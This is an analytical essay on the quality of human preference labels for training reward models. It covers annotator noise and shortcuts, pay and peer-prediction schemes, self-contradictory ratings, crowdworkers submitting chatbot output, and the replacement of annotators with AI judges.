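Experiments support the milder view of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the labels in a dataset with random ones before training reward models. The models held up fairly well when a quarter of the labels were random, and still learned something useful when half were. Moving every label by one step on the rating scale also did little harm, because the training method could learn to correct for it. This error is also shared, but unlike a preference for longer answers, it doesn't depend on what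 the answers contain.

Real annotators' mistakes are probably not spread evenly across comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public preference dataset are noisy, and notes that people disagree more over complex or ambiguous prompts. Much of this noise may be honest disagreement, since Anthropic's researchers differed from its crowdworkers on about 37% of comparisons. But if annotators guess mainly on hard comparisons, the reward model will learn least about the answers where it most needs human help.

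Shortcuts are also plausible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer fluent answers that are wrong. Annotators can make the same errors without copying one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress or distressing material could push many annotators in the same direction, and that averaging their labels would not remove this bias even if they worked independently. In the paper's example, a shift from 50% to 53% of labels moves the score difference by 0.12, which would more than triple the odds of the favoured answer at moderate training pressure. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured such a shift in preference data.

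### When checks reward the shortcut

On the comparison above, two careful annotators agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two who take the shortcut agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). One of each agree only 26% of the time. If 60% of annotators are careful, a careful annotator agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 51% of the time, and a shortcut-taker does so 48% of the time.

But the shortcut sometimes works, because the longer answer is sometimes better. If the longer answer is better in half the comparisons, shortcut-takers will agree with their colleagues 63% of the time overall, against 61% for careful annotators. A vendor that drops the people with the lowest agreement would start with the careful ones. Each round of dismissals would make the remaining pool worse, until the labels favoured the worse answer whenever it was longer.

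Economists met a version of this problem in peer grading, where students mark one another's essays. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied schemes that pay people according to how well their reports match other people's. Such schemes can make honest marking each student's best choice if everyone else is honest. But students can also match one another's marks by grading on something they see at a glance, such as an essay's length. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on the students' own reports can guarantee that honesty pays best.

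Some evidence suggests that people do this. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which workers on Mechanical Turk soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. People with no incentive to be truthful told the truth more often. However, the game was very simple, and players saw what each outcome would pay, which annotators do not. Gao and colleagues also cite other experiments in which people reported honestly.

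Honest reporting is harder to encourage through payment when comparisons are close. According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), payment schemes that make honesty worthwhile when people see things as simply good or bad generally fail to do so when opinions come in degrees. An annotator who slightly prefers A but expects most people to choose B has a reason to report B.

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme. The buyer compares a random sample of each person's judgements with those of a trusted evaluator, pays for agreement on that sample, and pays a flat rate for the rest. This gives people a reason to be honest whatever others do, and it needs fewer trusted judgements than schemes that also pay for agreement among peers. With preference data, the buyer again faces the problem that people may disagree with a trusted expert because their tastes differ.

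Golden questions catch annotators who pick the longer or more confident answer without reading only when that answer is wrong. Choosing the questions by a reward model's certainty could let these annotators pass. If the model already overrates long answers, the longer answer will win in many of the pairs it rates with the most certainty. The experts who screen the questions would need to include pairs in which the longer or more confident answer is clearly wrong.

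Yin, Su and Li reach a similar conclusion in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) about annotators who check an AI model's suggested labels. A lazy annotator can accept every suggestion, and accuracy checks expose this only when a suggestion is wrong. Under simple accuracy-based pay, the minimum pay that keeps annotators checking rises tenfold if the model's error rate falls from one in 20 to one in 200. Yin and colleagues propose deliberately making a few suggestions wrong and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for attention no longer depends on how often the model errs.

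### Who sets the contract, and why effort costs anything

In the principal-agent model, the company writes the contract and the annotator can only accept it, refuse it, or choose how hard to work. Marx would largely accept that description but object that the model takes the arrangement as given. In his account, the company can set the terms because it owns what annotators need in order to work, and they have little to live on besides what they earn from that work.

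The model uses a single number, which Liu and colleagues call "leisure utility", for what an annotator gains by refusing. It covers whatever the person would do instead, including working for another company, so the name doesn't suit an annotator with rent due and no other job. Marx and Esping-Andersen are largely concerned with what changes this number, such as unemployment benefit, which raises it, and a shortage of other work, which lowers it.

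The model also predicts lower pay for people with worse alternatives, as prediction 1 does. If the company could see effort, it would pay annotators just enough to compensate them for their effort and the alternatives they gave up, and would keep the rest of the gain. A bonus scheme that works perfectly can therefore produce excellent labels without making annotators any better off.

In the model, the company finds it worthwhile to buy more careful work from annotators with less choice, because their care costs less. Marxists may not expect this result about quality. Suppose that satisfaction from pay equals its square root, and that working carefully lowers satisfaction by one unit. An annotator whose alternatives are worth 4 units must be paid 16 to work carelessly and 25 to work carefully, so care costs the company 9. If the alternatives are worth only 2 units, the figures are 4 and 9,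 and care costs 5.

This does not contradict prediction 4, because careful annotators are not necessarily candid. They can read both answers closely and then report what the reviewer seems to want. If the test rewards that report, they count as diligent in the model.

The theories also differ on why effort needs a reward. *How Humans Help LLMs* treats it as human nature that effort becomes more burdensome as people exert more of it, though it also names exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of bad labels. For the young Marx, work becomes a burden when its product and purpose belong to someone else. On that view, annotators who had a say in the guidelines or a share in the result would need a smaller bonus to read carefully. Nearly all the InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey said they enjoyed the task, which fits neither account well.

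Either way, the vendor affects how hard it is to work carefully as well as the reward for doing so. Taking care is harder at the end of a long shift, and a bonus can't make an annotator read for ten minutes when the task expires after five.

A trial of guaranteed work would therefore be more informative if the vendor also offered a bonus for accuracy to some annotators with the guarantee and some without it. Golden questions on which the obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer would measure care, and an outside expert could judge whether annotators who disagreed with their reviewers were right.

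## PRISM and PluriHarms: ratings that contradict each other

Bonuses and golden questions may get annotators to read carefully, but careful reading helps only if annotators then form a judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether they do by finding people who had rated the same or nearly the same item twice. Many gave scores that were far apart. If they had no settled view to begin with, it is unclear how selling their judgement could have made it worse.

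### Two groups of paid raters

Annotators seldom rate the same answer twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two research datasets in which similar items happened to recur. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers from many countries through Prolific in late 2023. They paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Participants filled in a survey, then held six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial.

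Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it. In later turns, the participant rated two answers from the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what made an answer good, because they wanted people's own views.

The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), is about requests rather than answers. Li, Mire and colleagues asked people in the United States, also on Prolific, to rate from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for a chatbot to give a helpful answer to each of 150 prompts. The researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. The study paid $15 an hour, and the median participant took 65 minutes. Eight of the 108 participants failed attention checks, which left 100.

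Neither dataset consists of preference labels, although PRISM's ratings can be converted into comparisons. Participants also had far less at stake than people who annotate for a living, because each study was a single short job with no reviewer to please. Kirk and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' incentives may still make them unrepresentative of the wider population.

### How often people contradicted themselves

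Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares the meaning of texts to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences they saw within annotators. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% overstates how often ratings contradict each other. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. The 35.7% includes 106 cases in which annotators rightly scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher. Counting these cases as consistent lowers the rate to about 20%.

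The other three pairs are a cleaner test because the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair to be the same request in different words.

| Subject of the two prompts | Annotators whose scores differed by over 30 points | Change in average score between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 0.0 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | +1.1 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 24% | −14.9 |

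On the app prompts, many people contradicted themselves, but these errors were random and roughly cancelled out, so the average hardly moved. On the reactor prompts, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and more annotators of the same kind would not correct that. One annotator scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reasonable person might find the first reactor prompt, which mentions "ignoring alarms", more worrying than the second, which mentions maximising power.

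In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers. Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 pairs with the same prompt, answer and model, and sorted them by hand according to the probable cause of the inconsistency.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person had no opinion to report | 25 | An ordinary reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
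| Constructed preference: the person formed a view while rating | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the person misread or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political opinion, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers picked these 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the 25 non-attitudes (57%) cannot be used to estimate what share of all ratings lacks an opinion behind it. The sorting is also partly circular, because Ghafouri and colleagues classed a case as a non-attitude when they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the content. It is therefore unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like ended up in that category.

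A careless movement of the slider would look the same as a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who passed attention checks also contradicted themselves, but the checks in PluriHarms were the easily spotted kind that tell people what to select. The repeated ratings in PRISM were probably also close together in time. Some may have been on the screen at once, since a model's two answers in a later turn can be identical.

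Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%, and it probably comes from a wider pool of about 44,000 pairs that they used to check their results. If that pool includes different answers to the same prompt, we should expect even careful annotators to have scored many of those answers differently.

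### Answers without opinions, and opinions made on request

The idea of a non-attitude comes from research on voters. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) examined what the same Americans said about political issues in interviews years apart. On some issues their answers changed almost as if they had chosen at random. Converse concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway. People do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Annotators can also have little choice, because neither Anthropic's early scale nor NVIDIA's had a setting for "no preference".

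A constructed preference is different, because the person does weigh something, but only once asked. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes a Las Vegas casino experiment in which people chose between two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. When the experimenters asked for a selling price for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet priced the riskier one higher.

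Slovic's explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money, while a choice draws attention to the odds. How people are asked therefore affects what they prefer. An annotator could likewise rank the same answers differently when rating them on a slider than when choosing between two. Constructed preferences may also be short-lived. Simon (2008) found that changes in people's preferences during a decision had faded a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second.

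Reward models can handle some contradictory ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably use. They object to using choices that depend on something the chatbot should not learn from, such as the order of the answers, or that reflect no preference at all.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, dispute Converse's explanation. They asked people the same question, with two answer choices, twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. Better wording made little difference, and other research finds that people hold real opinions on many of the issues covered. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people choose, even when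 they know what they prefer.

If everyone were equally inconsistent, a 23% rate of change would mean that people picked their usual answer about 87% of the time. A developer could average out that much noise quite easily. People in these surveys gave the same answer twice 77% of the time, which is only slightly more often than InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another (72.6%). Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators may therefore be inconsistency within each of them, though the questions were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

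### Do inconsistent annotators judge harm differently?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random inconsistency in PluriHarms was related to what annotators thought, which makes it matter more. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how widely each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same person's scores, and counted a low ratio as consistent. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

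However, this ratio does not measure whether people would give the same answer twice. Suppose one annotator scores every prompt about hacking at 90, while another gives 20 to a student's question about how attacks work and 90 to a request for a working attack. The second annotator has a lower average and varies more within the theme, so the ratio tends to class them as inconsistent. But they may only be drawing finer distinctions, and Li and colleagues built the dataset to contain such gradations. The 13-point gap therefore shows that strict annotators vary less within a theme, but it is weaker evidence that annotators with unstable judgements are lenient.

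Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether the gap could change a verdict by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its harm score exceeded 50. They report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, however, verdicts changed on only 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, when the more consistent half voted alone. Verdicts changed on another 11 prompts when the less consistent half voted alone, and the 18.6% figure seems to combine the two counts.

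Even 11% would matter to a developer who buys only a few ratings per prompt. But verdicts on borderline prompts are the most likely to flip, and PluriHarms has an unusually large share of those prompts. A fair benchmark would be how many verdicts differ between two random halves of the annotators.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare reward models trained with and without the inconsistent annotators, and they leave open whether removing those annotators would help. The effect is hard to guess from ratings alone. If a person scores two answers 80 and 60 in the morning and 50 and 30 in the afternoon, both scores have fallen by 30 points, but the preference label is unchanged because the first answer still scores higher.

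### Was there a judgement to corrupt?

Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research on preferences best fits the third umpire. If he is right about annotators, they have no judgement on many items before they are asked to rate them. That would cast doubt on the simple case against the market, which assumes that annotators start with a sincere judgement and that selling it corrupts it.

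This is less of a problem for Marx's account than for the simple case. In his theory, workers sell their capacity to work, and the product comes into existence only when they use it. An annotator who forms a view during a paid hour fits that description well. Working conditions may then matter more, because the time limit, the guidelines and the previous task can all influence a view the annotator is still forming.

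The argument loses its standard of comparison, because nobody can show that a label is distorted by comparing it with an opinion the annotator never had. Researchers can still ask whether the label is factually right, whether the annotator would give it again, and whether better pay or more security would change it.

However, annotators already hold some views before they are asked for a rating. PluriHarms participants gave a few plainly harmful prompts an average rating of 92 and plainly harmless ones an average of 7, so they clearly had stable views at the extremes. Preference data mixes such cases with ones in which people have little basis for a judgement.

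These datasets also don't show that the market caused the contradictions. Everyone in each study worked at the same hourly rate, and voters in Converse's research contradicted themselves even though they had no vendor to satisfy. Ghafouri and colleagues found that income did not predict who was inconsistent in PluriHarms, which counts slightly against an explanation based on poverty, although income is a poor measure of how much someone depends on the next task.

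Markets can make people more consistent. Slovic mentions two experiments in which reversals like those in the casino disappeared after people had traded repeatedly, received feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. A bonus for self-consistency might make annotators more consistent too, but this would not prove that they had held their preferences beforehand.

### Strain as a source of shared error

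Work could influence judgement in a more specific way if, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, strain pushes many annotators in the same direction. Their version of the standard formula lets an answer's score depend on the annotator's state, s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A, s) − r(B, s))))

Here r(A, s) is how highly a person in state s values answer A. Preference data normally contains no record of s, so developers fit the reward model to an average over whatever states the annotators were in. If strained annotators supply a fraction f of the labels, and strain changes their chance of choosing A by δ, the overall share of labels for A is

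p = p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the share that annotators would give A without strain. Imagine a user who has just lost a parent. Answer A offers comfort at length, and answer B offers brief comfort and then suggests where to find help. Suppose annotators normally split evenly, but strained ones choose A 65% of the time. If they supply a fifth of the labels, A's share rises from 50% to 53%.

Shared working conditions make such a shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide only as much information as 48 independent annotators. They chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

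They predict that strained annotators will favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and delay practical advice, and that this preference will grow with exposure to distressing content. Chatbots trained on their labels should show the same style mainly on prompts about grief, abuse or loneliness, and much less on factual questions. These chatbots should also be more likely to offer support instead of a standard refusal when a user hints at suicide.

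Only the prediction about growing exposure concerns annotators directly, and testing it requires vendors' private records. The others concern what chatbots write, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company could produce the same pattern by deliberately making its chatbot warm. Their proposed pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly released model, on 200 prompts, but only to check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable.

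The hypothesis is untested. The evidence that data work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and no study has shown that strain changes which chatbot answer people prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that if labels stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and guidelines, that would count against their view.

PluriHarms might allow a simple first check. Each participant rated 150 prompts, many of them unpleasant, in a different random order. If Li and colleagues recorded the order, anyone with the data could see whether average harm ratings drifted over the hour. Any drift could come from fatigue rather than distress. An hour is also much shorter than the exposure Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have in mind, so finding no drift would not rule out an effect from longer exposure.

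### Varying pay and security at random

To find out whether the market changes people's judgements or people lack settled ones, researchers would need the same people to judge similar items under different pay and job security. Each annotator could spend one month with guaranteed work and another in which each new batch depended on reviewers' scores. Researchers would randomise the order of the months and separately assign a high or low hourly rate to each. Every comparison would appear under all four combinations of pay and security, but each annotator would see it under only one.

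Each session would repeat some comparisons after a gap, as in Jenke and King's surveys, sometimes with the two answers in reverse order. The reviewers' tastes should also vary at random, so that some annotators learn that reviewers favour brief practical answers and others that they favour long comforting ones. Otherwise, a shift towards comforting answers could come from either strain or a wish to please.

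| Explanation | Contradictions when work is insecure | Choices when work is insecure |
|---|---|---|
| No settled view | About as common as when work is secure | No consistent shift |
| Guessing the expected answer | Possibly fewer | Towards whatever the reviewers favour |
| Strain | Possibly more | Towards comforting answers, whatever the reviewers favour |

More than one row could be true. People who form their views on the spot might be especially easy to influence, so the researchers should check whether insecure work has its largest effect on the comparisons where people contradict themselves most. Insecure work may not be stressful for everyone, so a short stress questionnaire would help, as would separate results for emotional and factual prompts. Deliberately exposing people to distressing material would test the strain hypothesis more directly, but it could harm them and would need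 ethical review.

Detecting a shift from 50% to 53% would take about 4,400 independent labels in each condition. Using the same people in both months removes the effect of stable differences between them, but their first month may affect their second. Someone who has just had a month of well-paid, guaranteed work may have savings and so feel less pressure when the guarantee ends. The researchers should therefore also compare the groups on the first month alone.

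## Model output in place of human judgement

Hurried or undecided annotators still supply a judgement, but Prediction 5 was that sellers and buyers would replace that judgement with something cheaper. In *Capital*'s chapter on the working day, Marx describes a similar substitution in London's bread trade. Inquiries in the 1850s and 1860s found alum and sand in the loaves. About three-quarters of the city's bakers sold below the full price, and a rival testified that these "underselling" bakers survived by defrauding the public and getting 18 hours' work from their men for 12 hours' wages. Parliament passed a law against adulteration in 1860, which Marx dismisses as inoperative.

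In that story, the master adulterates the bread, and the journeyman baker is another of his victims. The closest parallel in the data market would be a vendor that sells machine labels as human ones. The available evidence is mostly about workers. Those on piece rates resemble small sellers because they deliver a product and keep any time they save. In both trades, the buyer cannot easily tell the real product from the substitute.

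### Chatbot text from paid workers

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how often crowd workers submit model output as their own. Around 1 June 2023 they paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed from summaries written by ChatGPT. It flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%), or 15 (33%) counting only those it rated at least 98% likely to be synthetic. Keystroke records supported the result, since the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. But the sample was small, and the task was tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

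A few weeks later, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* estimated that about a third of 161 people on Prolific used a chatbot for a similar task. It then tested ways to prevent this with another 720 people. Asking them directly not to use a chatbot, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking them to write "in your own words" made almost no difference.

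The chatbot summaries kept more of the abstract's keywords than the human summaries did (40% compared with 31%), a measure that earlier research had found correlates with people's ratings of quality. They were also much more alike than the human ones. A buyer who only wanted good summaries might have been happy with them, but the original task was meant to show how people summarise.

These figures are more than three years old, and later estimates depend heavily on the detector. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked language models to pick out AI-written answers in seven surveys. GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 6% of answers in the four surveys from 2021, presumably all by mistake, and 31% in the three from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the answers from 2021.

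Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of these, 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of those 100 had seen chatbot use in their data. This figure doesn't measure how many workers used chatbots or how many answers were affected, and some of the other 56 researchers may have missed it. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen chatbot use. The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

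### Detecting copied preference labels

None of these studies measured how often annotators copy their preference labels from a chatbot, and there seems to be no public estimate. An annotator who gives a chatbot two answers and clicks on its choice submits only an A or a B, with no writing style to examine. Golden questions do little to detect this, because a good chatbot usually gets the clear ones right. Repeated comparisons don't help much either, because a chatbot will often give the same verdict twice. The ChatGPT text that contributors sent to Scale's Bulba project shows that some people paid to train AI submit chatbot output as their written work.

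Peer prediction schemes, like those used in peer grading, score people's answers against one another's without knowing which are right. Rewarding agreement alone helps cheats here too, because people who copy the same chatbot agree almost perfectly. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, avoid this problem by having the buyer consult a chatbot too.

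The buyer groups the comparisons by the chatbot's verdict. Within one group, such as the comparisons where the chatbot chose A, the buyer measures how often two annotators give the same label to the same comparison. The buyer then measures how often their labels match when each judges a different comparison, and subtracts this second rate from the first.

Suppose that most people prefer A in 70% of the comparisons in the group and B in the other 30%, and that a careful annotator gives the popular answer 90% of the time. Two careful annotators agree on the same comparison 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Each chooses A in 66% of the comparisons, so their labels on different comparisons match 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). The score is the difference between these two rates, 0.27.

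An annotator who copies the chatbot chooses A for every comparison in the group. This matches a careful colleague's label 66% of the time, whether the two are judging the same comparison or different ones, so the copier scores zero. Two copiers also score zero, because they always match each other on both the same and different comparisons. Anyone who clicks at random scores zero too.

The score measures what annotators contribute beyond the chatbot's verdict. If careful annotators had nothing to add, they would score zero, just like those who copy the verdict, but then copying would not make the labels worse.

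Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons labelled by people recruited through Prolific. They replaced some annotators with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, clicked at random or almost always gave the most common label. A randomly chosen real annotator outscored a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time. The figure was 65% for simple agreement and 70% for the best of the other methods. Some real annotators scored below the average cheat, so a low score alone would be weak grounds for dismissing anyone.

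The method works best when the buyer and the cheating annotators use the same chatbot. If they use different ones, the annotators' labels can still contain information that the sorting has not removed, in which case copying gets a positive score. An annotator who reads both answers and combines their own view with the chatbot's is also hard to catch.

A buyer might be able to use the same idea against the habit of picking the longer answer. If the buyer sorted the comparisons by which answer is longer, instead of by a chatbot's verdict, an annotator who always picked the longer one would score zero.

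### Replacing annotators with AI judges

Buyers can openly substitute model output for human judgement, and Marx's discussion of machinery is more relevant to this than his discussion of bread. He writes that a machine becomes the worker's competitor, and that once it can handle the tool, the worker can no longer sell the skill of using it. But he did not expect employers to use every labour-saving machine, because they compare a machine's price with the wages it replaces. Americans had invented a stone-breaking machine, but the English did not use it because their stone-breakers were paid so little.

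According to Lambert, a human preference label in 2026 costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI label costs less than one cent. The gap varies with the task and the model. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling a TikTok comment for hate speech cost 8.3 cents with human annotators and 0.1 cents with GPT-5.2. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers cost a total of 41 pence per example. The researchers estimated that a self-hosted model would cost at most a quarter of a US cent per example, and GPT-5.2 Pro about 36 cents.

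Suppose an AI verdict on two chatbot answers also cost 36 cents, and an annotator needed six minutes to compare them. At GlobalLogic's starting wage of $16 an hour, the annotator's time would cost $1.60, so the model would be cheaper. At $2 an hour, slightly more than OpenAI's contractors in Kenya earned, the annotator's time would cost 20 cents, and the annotator would keep the job. If the AI verdict cost a quarter of a cent, it would be cheaper than the annotator at either wage.

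Anthropic began replacing some human labels in 2022, though cost was not its main stated reason. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) first had a chatbot criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to a short list of written principles, the "constitution". They trained it on the rewritten answers, then had it write two answers to each provocative prompt in a large set. A model compared each pair using one of the principles and chose the answer that fitted it better. These choices replaced crowdworkers' labels for harmlessness. The researchers kept human labels for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both kinds of label.

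Bai and colleagues wanted to be able to change the chatbot's goals without collecting new labels, and to state those goals in a few sentences that people could read. They also hoped to prepare for AI systems that people could not supervise unaided. Finally, they wanted to correct a fault in the human labels. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the earlier chatbot had learned to avoid controversial questions.

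Crowdworkers who tested the new chatbot found it less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than chatbots trained on human labels for harmlessness. But Anthropic had told them for this test to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. If the original annotators had received that instruction, their labels might have produced much of the same improvement.

The following year, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue. Lambert now recommends trying AI feedback first, though he expects larger projects to add human labels later. He reports that companies often see their human data as a major advantage over competitors, and that some researchers have recently sent difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

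Human and AI judgements can also be closely linked. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, the AI judges received nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled comparisons as examples.

### What the same money buys

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI preference data on equal budgets. They trained three small open models to be helpful and to summarise Reddit posts. They put the cost of a human comparison at $1.30. An AI comparison cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries, including the cost of generating the conversation and both answers. For helpfulness, $1,000 would therefore buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI ones. They measured quality by how often another AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

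With AI data, the models made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off or got worse. At budgets up to $1,000, human data never did better than AI data. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models became more helpful than they had with AI data at any budget. On summaries, human data never matched AI data. Llama-3.1-8B's best win rate was 72% when trained on AI data, compared with 59% when trained on $13,000 of human data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

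AI labels are clearly cheaper than human ones, but that does not make each label better. For helpfulness, 10,000 human comparisons cost $13,000, and $100 would buy about as many AI comparisons. So with roughly equal numbers of comparisons, human data was ahead for at least two of the three models.

The experiment also varied the answers, not just who judged them. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers in each dataset. A fairly recent model had written those answers in the AI data, while the human data on summaries dates from 2020. Some of the AI data's advantage on summaries may therefore have come from better examples to copy. In a cleaner test, people and an AI would label the same pairs of answers.

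Using an AI judge to pick the winners could also favour models trained on AI data. To check the judge, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and the other 76%. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so their verdicts are a weak standard for testing the judge.

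### When the judge learned from annotators

AI judges usually depend on the labour of the people they replace. Developers usually train capable chatbots on human preferences before using them as judges, and some train judges directly on preference labels. In Marx's terms, the judge is past labour that works "gratuitously" once its owner has covered the cost of making and running it. Annotators are paid once for a label, but developers can use a judge trained on it indefinitely.

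A model judge can also keep repeating annotators' shared errors. Suppose that in a certain kind of comparison the longer answer is worse, but 55% of annotators choose it. A reward model trained on their labels would score the longer answer only 0.20 higher. A judge that has learned which answer is more popular might choose the longer one 95% of the time, and a reward model trained on the judge's labels would score it 2.94 higher. A developer who looked only at the judge's labels could not tell that the annotators had been divided.

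Asking the judge several times does little to solve this. Banerjee and colleagues had their labelling judge vote 32 times on each pair, with the answers in random order. On helpfulness, about 92% of votes matched the majority for the pair. Randomising the order offsets a preference for whichever answer comes first, but a preference for long answers would affect every vote in the same way. Lambert notes that AI judges also tend to rate their own answers above those of other models.

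He calls human data "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data the reverse. That is a reasonable rule of thumb for careful annotators, but annotators who share a shortcut produce labels that are both noisy and biased. A judge model trained on those labels may lose the noise but keep the bias.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats an AI judge as biased whenever its chance of preferring an answer differs from people's, and combines many AI labels with a smaller number of human ones. This approach makes copying by annotators a more serious problem. If a judge disagrees with careful people on 20% of comparisons, but 40% of the supposedly human labels are copies of its verdicts, the developer will measure only 12% disagreement. Any correction based on those labels will then be too small.

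Model output can replace human judgement even when annotators don't cheat. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw a language model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. They often adopted the suggestions and felt more confident, but did not work any faster. When the researchers used these labels to test models, measured accuracy for some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers who pay people to review an AI judge's verdicts may therefore get mostly agreement with those verdicts.

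### When the substitute is better

Replacing annotators with models can also improve labels, especially when a task has a right answer. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people and language models whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, singular or generic. Crowdworkers were right about 69% of the time, and selected students were right 81% of the time. The best model, Kimi K3, reached 94.5%, compared with 86% for a majority vote of 48 people, though one student scored 95.7%.

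Some of the participants' mistakes revealed an inconsistency in the instructions, which said to count words such as "everyone" as plural. Many participants seem to have ignored this rule because it conflicted with the rest of the scheme, while models followed the instructions more closely. Hartmann points out that annotators in an ordinary job might have asked about the inconsistency and so improved the instructions. Counting the participants' answers on these words as correct would have raised the better human annotators' scores by only about one percentage point, so the inconsistency does not explain the models' lead.

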